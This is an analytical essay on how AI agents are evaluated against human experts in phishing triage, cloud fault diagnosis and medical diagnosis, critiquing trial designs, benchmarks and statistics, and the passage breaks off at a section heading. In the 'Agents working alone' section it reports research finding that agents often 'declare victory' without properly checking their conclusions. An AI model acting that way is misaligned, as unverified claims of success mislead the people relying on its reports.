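Recall is difficult to measure outside a test. The agent closed 860 alerts, of which 5 were real. If an analyst audits 100 of them at random, there is about a 54% chance that the sample contains none of the 5 and the agent appears to have missed nothing.

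### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing, which means attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Microsoft makes the agent and employs Bono. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company, and Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

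- The control group (52 analysts) judged emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent had called malicious first. They also saw its verdicts, short explanations and a statement of how often it was right.
- The "blind" group (59) worked in the same order as the aware group but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had set the order.

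Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, source text, attachments and a record of what the links led to. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers had examined the sample closely and found that 11 were malicious.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, which left no mistakes for the analysts to react to. Bono therefore planted two mistakes in each queue by labelling one harmless email malicious and one malicious email harmless, with plausible explanations. This lowered the agent's apparent precision and recall to 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples.

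The trial's headline results describe a way of working that no group used. In the product, the agent closes emails it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest, whereas the aware group judged all 25 emails. Bono combined the group's verdicts on the emails the agent had flagged with the agent's verdicts on the others. On this calculation, aided analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and Bono reports a 77% improvement in F1. Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes, which was true on the original 93 emails. The table also gives results for an agent with 80% precision and recall.

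| | Control group | Aided, agent always right | Aided, agent at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

At 80%, the productivity gain falls to about fivefold. If 20% of reported emails are malicious instead of 12%, it falls further, to 3.1-fold, because there are fewer harmless emails to hide from the analysts. Comparing the aware and blind groups, Bono attributes about 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to hiding harmless emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

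The effect on missed attacks is less clear than Bono suggests. With the agent at 80%, aided analysts found 70% of malicious emails, while the control group found 79%. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduces the difference to 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. But one of the trial's questions was whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work, and a non-significant loss of 4 points does not show that it did.

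The payment scheme also affects the comparison. Part of the analysts' pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Under this scheme, an analyst earns the most points by flagging any email with more than a 20% chance of being malicious. The control group wrongly flagged about 35% of harmless emails, which lowered their F1 score even though the scheme partly encouraged it. Aided analysts had fewer chances to make this mistake because, in Bono's calculation, the agent had already closed most harmless emails. Accuracy would be an even worse measure than F1 here. With 12% of emails malicious, the control group's error rates give an accuracy of about 67%, while someone who called every email harmless would score 88% without catching any malicious ones.

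The aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did, but about the same time overall. They did not simply accept the agent's warnings. They agreed with 88% of its correct warnings, while the control group, who never saw the warnings, called 82% of the same emails malicious. The aware group also wrongly accepted 54% of the planted false warnings, not much more than the 48% of those emails that the control group flagged. They were much less careful when the agent called a malicious email harmless, and missed 46% of these attacks, compared with 17% in the control group.

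Bono argues that this supports hiding emails that the agent considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with the agent about them. But the aided analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared, and they would have caught none if those emails had been hidden. The planted mistakes may also differ from the agent's real ones, because Bono wrote their explanations to avoid any obvious conflict with the email.

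### Simulated investigations and real tickets

In a test by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, analysts who used an agent called Dropzone completed simulated investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy (*Beyond the Hype*, 2025). The Alliance's press release (2025) presents the study as a joint report with Dropzone AI, which makes the agent, but the company's *Beyond the Hype* page advertises it as independent data with "No vendor spin". It is unclear who paid for the study.

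Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* describes a reasonably designed study that randomly assigned 148 participants to work with either Dropzone's AI agent or the ordinary tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Each participant investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and one about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. Analysts using Dropzone were 45% faster on the file alert and 61% faster on the login alert.

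The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile. Virtualization Review reports accuracy of 97% for assisted analysts and 86% for unassisted analysts on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. Those gains of 11 and 4 percentage points, or about 13% and 5% in relative terms, are well below the 22–29% in the headline. The Alliance may have defined accuracy differently. The improvement in speed is the safer result to quote.

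The study's two scenarios concentrated on escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm a malicious finding, so they did not test how analysts dismiss hundreds of false alarms in a queue where nearly everything is harmless. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that the agent did not make people overconfident. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, because both groups were equally confident on the first alert even though the unassisted analysts were 86% accurate and the assisted ones 97%.

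Work on real alerts is rarer and much smaller in scale. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a paper for a workshop at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou described an agent they had built for a university's security operations centre. It uses gpt-oss, a model the university can run on its own computers, so sensitive records stay there. The agent searches several tools that analysts normally consult one by one, then drafts a report. Two researchers who had worked at the centre as entry-level analysts divided eight real tickets between them and handled each twice, once by hand and once with the agent.

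| Order | Time by hand | Time with the agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 63 min 34 s | 27 min 45 s | 56% |
| With the agent first (4 tickets) | 41 min 34 s | 39 min 56 s | 4% |
| All tickets | 105 min 8 s | 67 min 41 s | 36% |

Banstola and colleagues report an average time saving of about 40%, slightly more than their times imply. Whether a ticket was investigated first by hand or with the agent made a large difference, because people are faster the second time. Alternating the order helps, but comparing only first investigations avoids the problem. Those took just under 16 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the agent, a saving of 37%. This compares four tickets with four different ones, so one unusual ticket could change the result a lot. The researchers were also testing their own tool, and the times do not measure whether its conclusions were right.

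### Finding faults in cloud systems

A large website usually consists of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. When one fails, errors often appear in several others, and an engineer has to work back to the source using logs, measurements such as memory use, and traces, which record which program called which. Researchers can deliberately break a test system, so that they know the cause, and then ask an agent what went wrong.

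Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on 59 incidents in systems that run on Kubernetes, widely used software for running and connecting microservices. The agent searches a saved snapshot of the incident and lists the components that caused it. If the list omits any true cause, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is the share of listed components that are true causes. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%. By autumn, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page with 56.2%. Step 5 Preview was next at 55.6%, a difference that means little with only 59 incidents.

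Listing wrong components lowers the score, so the 56.2% is not the share of incidents the agent solved. If every incident had one cause, an agent that always found it but also listed one component that was not at fault would score 50%. An agent that gave the exact answer half the time and missed the cause otherwise would also score 50%. Many engineers would prefer the first agent, since they could check two components quickly. Some models lost points for listing the software that had injected the fault, although it did literally cause the incident.

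*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results under a more lenient scoring rule. It used ITBench, the IBM dataset behind ITBench-AA, and measured only the share of true causes that the agent listed. Agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 75.5% and 12.4%, respectively. The harness also differed from ITBench-AA's, so the scoring rule does not explain the whole gap between the two sets of results.

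Scores on OpenRCA, an older benchmark of 335 incidents from telecom, banking and online-market systems, look much worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's own agent with five models, for a total of 1,675 runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the component, the time and the reason all right in 12.5% of incidents. Kim and colleagues then used Claude Code to look for 12 kinds of mistake in the records and checked its classifications themselves. The agents misread data in 71.2% of runs, left relevant components or measurements unexamined in 63.9%, and mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9%.

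These mistakes were common with all five models, so Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design. One model plans the investigation and passes instructions to another, which writes the code and returns a summary, so the planner never sees the data. In a test on 70 banking incidents, warning the planner about the common mistakes did not help. It acknowledged the warnings and then misread the data as before.

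More recent work supports that explanation. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, compared five published agents, including the OpenRCA one, with three simple harnesses that leave the investigation to the model. One simple harness puts the evidence into a single request, another lets the model query the data, and the third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. The test used 90 cases from eight public datasets and counted how often the first answer was a true cause. With three mid-priced models, the results were:

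| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Simple harnesses | 65–77% |
| Published agents with partly fixed procedures | 16–53% |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% |

Stronger models reached up to 87% with the simple harnesses. In one case, a shop's cart program logged 609 refused connections to the inventory program during the incident, up from 43 before it. A model given this log line in a single request named the inventory program. One of the published agents follows written procedures and does not read such a line if the procedure it selects has no step for reading logs.

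The jump from 12.5% to 87% overstates how much agents have improved. Bi and colleagues asked agents only for the faulty component, not for the time of the fault or the reason for it. They also screened 542 cases, of which 348 passed. One reason for rejecting a case was that neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault. This removes unsolvable cases, like those that OpenAI found in coding benchmarks, but it may also remove faults that an engineer could find and a model could not. The comparison between harnesses is more reliable because all of them were tested on the same cases with the same models.

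In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate reasoning by giving six open models prepared alerts and a map of the system instead of raw data. They repeated 300 faults under different conditions to produce 48,000 scenarios. Each model proposed three explanations. The best model's three included the right component and type of fault in 36% of cases on the smaller system and about 9% on the larger one, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. The models are small or old by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence of what today's leading agents can do.

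The reasoning failures they catalogued may persist after the scores are out of date. A model judge checked 3,073 records for 16 kinds of failure. Correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common when a model settled on one explanation too early, chose its evidence arbitrarily, repeated itself without progress or ignored later evidence against its view. Other failures appeared more often in successful records. A record counted as successful if any of its three explanations was right, and models often invented weak second and third explanations to fill the list, so a successful record could also contain unsupported claims.

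Grading is harder when the agent writes its diagnosis in prose. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) examined automatic scores that count the words a diagnosis shares with the reference answer. Written causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is a symptom already mentioned in the incident summary. An answer can therefore score well by repeating the symptom in the same words as the reference, even if it misses the cause. One model correctly described a problem with file uploads but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer.

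Even with sound grading, the best agent on average may not be the best for a particular company. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, audited rankings of 16 fault-finding methods on 11 systems. Suppose one method beats another by 12 points on one system and 6 on a second, but loses by 6 on a third. Its average lead is 4 points, smaller than the spread of about 9 points (the standard deviation of the three differences). Among published methods, 14 of the 15 average leads larger than their spread held on every system, while 6 of the 8 other leads reversed on at least one. None of the 21 papers whose released material the researchers could reach provided enough results to recompute all its main comparisons.

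Those methods were statistical programs, but the rankings of agents built on language models can reverse in the same way. On the two applications in *Cloud-OpsBench*, GLM-5.1 scored 78% on one and 53% on the other, while GPT-5 scored 68% on both. GPT-5 leads by 2.5 points on average, but that would be a poor reason to choose it for a system like the first application.

None of these fault-finding studies appears to report how well human engineers do on the same cases. They compare agents with one another, with statistical methods or with random guessing. A score of 56% might be well below or well above an engineer's, depending on the engineer's available time and knowledge of the system.

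### Explaining why a figure changed

Data and financial analysts make a similar diagnosis when a manager asks why sales fell. Suppose the online shop took 10,000 orders averaging £50 last month and 9,000 averaging £48 this month, so revenue fell by £68,000. A program can check an analyst's statement that £50,000 of the fall came from fewer orders and £18,000 from smaller ones. But the split depends on a convention, since valuing the lost orders at this month's average instead of last month's gives £48,000 and £20,000.

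The manager probably wants to know why customers ordered less. The outage, a competitor's sale and the end of a holiday could all have contributed, and nobody can rerun the month without one of them. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark, AA-AnalystAgent, of quantitative questions that a business or data analyst might answer from spreadsheets and documents. A good score shows that an agent can find the £68,000, but doesn't show whether it can explain the figure. The results on phishing and cloud faults don't show how agents compare with human analysts at this kind of explanation either. A sound comparison would need cases where someone had independently established the cause, perhaps through an experiment on prices, and would have to give both sides the same records and time.

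### Agents working alone

The phishing trial also compared the agent with unaided analysts. On the 93 emails, the agent's F1 was 1.00 and the control group's was 0.53. Analysts who reviewed the agent's warnings scored 0.93, slightly worse than the agent alone, because they rejected 12% of its correct warnings. However, only 11 of the emails were malicious, and catching all 11 is consistent with a true recall as low as about 72%. On Microsoft's larger internal samples, the agent's recall was about 80%, almost the same as the control group's 79% in the trial. Its precision on those samples was also about 80%, far above the control group's 42%, although the emails were different and the trial's payment scheme encouraged false alarms. The agent may therefore be about as good as an unaided analyst at catching phishing and much better at not flagging harmless email.

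Microsoft's product already lets the agent close emails it considers harmless without human review. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It flags 120 emails, including 96 of the malicious ones, and closes 880, including the other 24. If analysts read the closed emails and performed as the aware group did, they would catch about 13 of the 24, but they would have to read 880 more emails and would raise about 120 false alarms. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful phishing email does, which F1 does not measure.

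On system faults, the best agents named a true cause first in up to 87% of Bi and colleagues' cases, with no help from a person during the investigation. But each agent received the period of the incident, an earlier period for comparison and a list of possible causes. Every case also contained a fault, so agents lost no points for always blaming something. In a company, an agent would also have to recognise when nothing was wrong.

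An agent would also have to know when to stop investigating. Sebin and colleagues examined 310 records of agents working on ITBench incidents and found that agents often "declare victory" without properly checking their conclusions. These faulty checks were the strongest predictor of failure, although they also occurred in some successful runs. The researchers recommend that software outside the model require evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can finish. That is feasible for an outage, because engineers can see whether the site has recovered. But when an agent wrongly closes a phishing alert, there may be no sign of the mistake until someone uses the stolen password.

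## Agents and doctors on medical diagnosis

By the time a patient leaves hospital, a doctor has usually recorded a diagnosis. Researchers can then present the case from the patient's arrival, without the diagnosis, to both an agent and doctors who never met the patient. The doctors' results provide the human baseline that the studies of cloud faults lacked. The usefulness of that baseline depends on how the correct diagnosis was established and which of their usual resources the doctors had to work without.

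### Emergency cases replayed from records

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called MIRA on the records of 574 patients from a Boston hospital. The patients had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. A second language model played the patient in a text chat, using only the history in the patient's notes. MIRA could request an examination, blood tests or scans, and the software returned the results from the record. If the hospital had never done a test, MIRA got no result. A diagnosis counted as right if it matched the main diagnosis the hospital recorded at discharge.

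By that standard, MIRA was right in 88.9% of cases. On a subset of 311 cases, it scored 87.8%, while four board-certified physicians, who have finished their specialist training, scored 78.1%, a difference of about 30 cases. A second group of two board-certified physicians and four doctors still in training scored 71.1%.

The doctors worked under the same conditions as MIRA, but those conditions suit a program better than a person. The doctors typed questions to a simulated patient whom they could not see or touch. To make the task harder for the agent, Ferber and colleagues had also removed the ready-made panels that let a doctor order a standard set of blood tests at once, so the doctors presumably had to pick each measurement from a list of 246. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood measurements in the records, and the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. Working through a long list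 is tedious for a person, so the interface may explain part of MIRA's lead in diagnosis. That lead was widest for pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%), which doctors usually confirm by measuring an enzyme in the blood.

Four doctors are also a small sample, however many cases they see. If they shared the cases equally, one doctor who scored 20 points below the other three would have lowered the average by 5 points, about half of MIRA's lead. MIRA's even larger lead over the six doctors in the second group makes it less likely that one low scorer explains the whole difference.

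The cases are easier than those in an ordinary shift in one important respect. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched the one at discharge, because they wanted cases that a doctor could solve with the first day's evidence. This excludes the patients who would benefit most from a second opinion, those whose illness misled the first doctors who saw them. It also means that the original emergency doctors would score close to 100% on the test, since any case they got wrong was excluded. The 78.1% is therefore the score of doctors working through a chat window with someone else's records, and it is a poor measure of how often emergency doctors are right.

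### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

Suppose a patient arrives with a cough, a fever and a faint shadow on a chest X-ray. The hospital records pneumonia and gives antibiotics, and the patient recovers. The shadow might have been an old scar and the illness a virus that would have passed anyway, but nobody would find out, because the recovery seems to confirm the diagnosis. A diagnosis of appendicitis is easier to check, because a surgeon usually removes the appendix and a pathologist can examine it.

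MIRA matched the record in 98.6% of appendicitis cases, 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonias. Both groups of doctors also did comparatively badly on the two infections. Those infections may be harder to diagnose, but less accurate records of them would produce the same pattern.

If the errors in the records are unrelated to the mistakes of whoever takes the test, they lower everyone's score. Let $a$ be the share of patients that an agent diagnoses correctly and $e$ the share of records that are wrong. If the agent never happens to repeat a recorded error, then

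$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e)$$

If 5% of records are wrong, a perfect agent would score only 95%. An agent that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly would score 85.5%, and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly would score 76%. The agent's lead would shrink from 10 points to 9.5, but it would still rank above the doctors.

The ranking can reverse if one side tends to make the same mistakes as the hospital. In the example below, 10 of 100 records are wrong, and anyone who disagrees with a wrong record has the right diagnosis.

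| | Matches among 90 correct records | Matches among 10 wrong records | Score | Patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 88 | 1 | 89% | 97 |
| Agent | 88 | 8 | 96% | 90 |

An agent might pick up a hospital's habits from the record. MIRA could see only the results of tests the hospital had done, so the existence of a scan hinted at what the original doctors had suspected. The doctors in the study had the same hint, but an agent that requests more tests has more chances to use it.

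A correct record can also cause problems if the doctor who wrote it left out something they knew. The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) gives the example of details that a doctor notices when seeing a patient but does not write down. Two physicians reviewed 600 cases for missing evidence and excluded 26, mostly because a scan or report from elsewhere was absent. They did not dispute any of the 26 recorded diagnoses. Another physician then checked a random sample of 90 cases and confirmed the diagnosis in all of them.

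A result of 90 out of 90 is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 4%. The check was also lenient, because the physician was confirming a stated diagnosis from a file written largely by people who believed it. In an independent check, several physicians would each make a diagnosis without seeing the recorded one. Ferber and colleagues recruited doctors to work on the same incomplete files partly because they recognise that a single recorded label can mislead.

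### Difficult published cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes teaching cases in which a doctor reasons through a puzzling illness before learning the diagnosis. The published diagnoses are probably more reliable than ordinary discharge codes, because the journal selects cases that doctors eventually solved. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint from Microsoft, turned 304 of these cases into interactive exercises. A doctor or an agent decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file answers the questions.

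Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model simulate a panel of doctors who challenge each other's diagnoses and consider what each test costs. In the 2025 experiment, it reached 80% accuracy with OpenAI's o3 model, while 21 general doctors averaged 20%. Doctors routinely consult guidelines and colleagues, but those in the experiment were not allowed to use the internet, according to Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds*.

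The version that appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026 relaxed this rule. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives accuracies of about 83% for MAI-DxO with GPT-5, 36% for doctors with reference materials and 22% for doctors without them. The headline's "up to 4 times" uses the doctors without references, and the ratio falls to 2.3 against those who had them. Microsoft also added 325 emergency admissions, on which the ratio is 1.7.

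| Cases | AI system | Doctors | Conditions for the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 published teaching cases | 83.2% | 22% | no reference materials |
| The same 304 cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | reference materials allowed |
| 325 emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% | reference materials allowed |
| 311 emergency cases with eight conditions (MIRA) | 87.8% | 78.1% | same chat and tests as the agent |

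The AI systems' scores lie within 8 points of each other, while the doctors' scores range from 22% to 78%. Doctors scored 46.8% on one emergency set and 78.1% on the other, even though both sets draw on records from the same Boston hospital. Ferber and colleagues used eight conditions and screened the files for completeness, whereas Microsoft's cases included rare disorders, which probably explains much of the difference in doctors' scores. Headlines that an AI system is some number of times better than doctors therefore mostly reflect the cases and rules used in the test.

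Microsoft's comparison did not include specialists. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex. A general doctor who recognises that a patient needs a haematologist has done the job well, but the benchmark gives no credit for a referral.

The teaching cases also include no healthy people and no mild illness. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that they did not know how often the system would diagnose a disease that the patient did not have. A system that favours rare diagnoses will score better on the teaching cases, but it would harm patients in general practice, where most people who come in tired have nothing rare. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, but they include only patients whom a hospital decided to admit.

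Most of the lead over doctors seems to come from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the teaching cases at an estimated \$8,400 per case. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO added about 4 points and cut the cost by about \$3,000. On the emergency cases, it made almost no difference to accuracy or cost. It helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost a half to a third as much as the doctors', but the savings are estimates, and no hospital has actually saved that money.

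OpenAI's o1 model had already done well on similar cases from the same journal. Parsons, a physician who teaches at the University of Virginia, cites a study published in *Science* in April 2026, in which o1 was 78% accurate on complex cases from that journal and outperformed experienced doctors on real emergency patients. The emergency cases weren't written to be solvable, but their correct answers had to come from what doctors concluded later, with all the problems of a recorded diagnosis. There were also only 76 of these patients, so the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The study is therefore better evidence that o1 can compete with doctors than of how large its advantage is.

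Parsons also describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT alone diagnosed complex cases better than physicians who could use ChatGPT. Similarly, in a small sample from Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts rejected some of the agent's correct warnings. Doctors may do the same because they have no good way to tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one.

### Deciding what to do about a diagnosis

Parsons argues that diagnosis is a different kind of task from management, which means deciding what to do next. A diagnosis puts the patient in a category, and usually one category is right. In management, several options are often reasonable, and the best one depends on the patient.

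His example is two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, who have a slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, which risks incontinence and sexual side effects, or have regular tests and be treated only if the cancer grows. In a British trial that followed 1,643 men for a median of 15 years, about 3 in 100 died of the cancer, with little difference between treatment and monitoring. However, the cancer spread about twice as often in the men assigned to monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does, and he has watched a friend suffer through radiation, so his doctor recommends monitoring. Both plans are good, even though the men have the same diagnosis.

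This is a strong argument against scoring management with a single answer key, but a weaker one against scoring it at all, because a plan can still be plainly wrong. For example, prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to is a mistake whatever the patient wants. Ferber and colleagues had a physician check MIRA's decisions for 56 patients without knowing whether they came from the agent or a doctor. The physician found no allergy conflicts, dangerous drug interactions or unsafe opioid prescriptions.

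A modified version of MIRA was also tested on deciding who needed a hospital bed, with 80 constructed cases and two scoring systems that doctors use for this decision. It sent home nobody who should have stayed, but it admitted 6 of the 20 patients with a blood clot in the lung who could have gone home. A grader can count those six admissions, but whether they are acceptable for the sake of missing nobody depends on how many beds the hospital has and how patients feel about spending a night there.

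Parsons also says that an AI system does not know what a patient has been through. This is partly a lack of information. Tomás's doctor has treated him for years, but a doctor meeting him for the first time would know no more about his friend's radiation than an agent would, and either could ask. Researchers can test whether agents ask and whether they change the plan when they hear the answer.

### Treatment plans graded against guidelines

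*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE, Google's medical agent, with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Actors played the patients by text chat and went through every case twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, without knowing which was which. After each visit, AMIE or the doctor filled in a form with the likely diagnoses and a plan. Three specialists then rated the plan, also without knowing who had written it.

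Each case had a definite diagnosis and a reference plan for each visit, which the case writers based on two collections of British guidelines. AMIE and the doctors could both consult a library of 627 guideline documents. The table shows the percentage of plans that the specialists rated favourably, with AMIE's figure first and the doctors' second.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
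| Overall plan appropriate | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| Treatments appropriate | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| Treatments aligned with guidelines | 91 / 87 | 93 / 75 | 97 / 79 |

The biggest gap is in precision, meaning whether the plan names the drug, dose and duration. In a clinic, a doctor prescribing an antibiotic selects it in an ordering system that often fills in a standard dose, and a pharmacist may check the order. The doctors in the study had neither aid and had to type everything. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted in The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, said that many of AMIE's advantages came from precise and complete plans rather than clear differences in clinical correctness. The specialists' ratings of errors partly support her. At the third visit, 98% of AMIE's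 plans and 89% of the doctors' were free of significant errors, a real difference but much smaller than the one in precision.

The journal's referees also had doubts about the comparison. In the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), a physician referee objected that a doctor in a sample arthritis case had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions, and said other physicians shared the concern. The same referee thought a case about a rare tumour looked contrived. Another asked whether it was fair to judge doctors from Canada and India by British guidelines. Liévin and colleagues reply in the paper that the doctors had unlimited time to read the guidelines, but concede that the doctors may not have known them well.

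The third complaint came from a referee who asked how a difference between 100% and 98% could have a p-value below 0.001. The published paper still reports a p-value below 0.001 for a difference between 100% and 97%. This cannot be right with 100 pairs of plans, because if only three pairs differ and all three favour AMIE, the test gives a p-value of 0.25. The problem does not affect the large differences in the table, but the small ones call for some caution.

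AMIE's results show that an agent can produce treatment plans that specialists accept, at least when the case has a good answer. They do not refute Parsons, because the study mostly left out the situation he describes. Liévin and colleagues say they designed the scenarios to have definitive answers so that raters could score them reliably. The guidelines were also used at every stage. BMJ Group's *BMJ Best Practice* describes its guidance, one of the two collections, as a resource used to "develop, ground, and evaluate" AMIE. An agent that retrieves passages from the guidelines has an advantage when a grader asks whether its plan follows them. The specialists' ratings of overall appropriateness are less affected, since specialists could approve a sensible plan that departed from the guidelines.

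Checking advice against a guideline cannot show whether it is good advice for Marcus or Tomás. If the guideline permits both treatment and monitoring, a plan to operate on Tomás agrees with it. But guidelines tend to address one disease at a time, so this one may not account for his heart failure, which makes the operation a poor idea. Liévin and colleagues themselves note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. Some departures are mistakes and others reflect knowledge of the patient or the clinic, so a grader who treats every departure as an error could rank a novice above an expert.

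The study tried to measure what guidelines miss. Specialists rated the plans on ten features of good management, including how well AMIE or the doctor weighed the patient's preferences and chose between several defensible options. The actors rated seven of the ten. In a typical comparison AMIE won 47% of the time, the doctors won 7%, and the rest were ties. This is some evidence that people can compare management decisions even when there is no single right answer. But the rating scheme is new and, as a referee complained, nobody outside the project has validated it. The actors can also report whether AMIE asked about their fears, but not what the treatment's side effects are like to live with, because they don't receive the treatment.

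On medication questions with a definite answer, AMIE's lead was smaller. AMIE and doctors took a multiple-choice test based on official drug information, which both could consult. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 57.9% and the doctors 47.8%. On the easier ones, AMIE scored 73.8% and the doctors 67.4%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

All of these figures come from old models. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and MIRA on GPT-4o and o1-preview. When Google's researchers tested AMIE's setup with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model did little or no better in simulated consultations than it did without the setup. Current agents would probably score higher on the same cases, but the cases would still differ from work in a clinic.

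### Studies in real clinics

A simulation cannot show whether patients recover faster, return to hospital less often or live longer. To find out, researchers have to let an agent influence the care of some patients and not others. Several projects have moved towards such a comparison, but they were designed to answer different questions.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists assessed real patients' heart scans and test results with or without the model, AMIE. Subspecialists then graded the assessments without knowing which ones had been written with AMIE's help. This comparison can show whether AMIE improves a cardiologist's written assessment, but the trial did not follow the patients, so it cannot show whether their health improved.

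*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE in a primary care clinic. Feasibility studies usually test whether a system can work safely with real patients, and are too small to detect a difference in health. OpenAI and Penda Health have brought AI further into daily practice with an assistant that makes suggestions to primary care physicians, who make the final decision. Because the assistant can change what a physician prescribes, comparing visits with and without it could show an effect on patients.

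Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose records supplied MIRA's cases. Patients who consent will use the system alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This protects patients from the system's mistakes but also prevents the system from improving their health. If MAI-DxO and a doctor disagree, the researchers will need later evidence, such as a biopsy, to learn which was right. There may be no such evidence when they disagree about management, because the patient follows only one plan.

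A trial of patient outcomes has to be large because serious harm is fairly rare. Suppose 4% of patients normally return to hospital within a month and an agent reduces this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 5,300 patients in each group, or more if they randomize whole clinics instead of individual patients. An agent may also score higher on diagnosis without improving outcomes. For example, it might correctly identify a bacterial pneumonia that a doctor had called bronchitis, when the doctor would have prescribed the same antibiotic anyway.

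## Can strategic judgement be scored by its outcomes?

A hospital can let an agent influence the care of thousands of patients and compare them with thousands of others, but the online shop can choose only one host. Suppose its directors consult two advisers, each of which could be a person or an agent. One recommends staying with the current host and the other recommends switching. The shop switches, and its profits rise by a third over the next three years.

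The rise in profits is only weak evidence that the second adviser was right. Profits may have risen because a competitor closed, or because the engineers moved the site so carefully that a poor plan worked. Staying might have been even better. Suppose hosting has little effect on profits, so that the shop would prosper 70% of the time after the better choice and 60% after the worse one. If both advisers seemed equally credible beforehand, the good result raises the chance that leaving was the better choice from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or about 54%.

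The argument that outcomes cannot score strategic judgement generalises from cases like this one. It has six premises:

1. Results come late.
2. Cases are few.
3. Luck and execution affect the result as well as the decision.
4. Nobody observes what the rejected option would have led to.
5. The choice changes what rivals do.
6. People disagree about the goal.

All six describe the choice of host fairly well. But an evaluator doesn't have to score a single decision by how the company did afterwards, and most replies to the argument propose scoring something else.

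### Waiting for results

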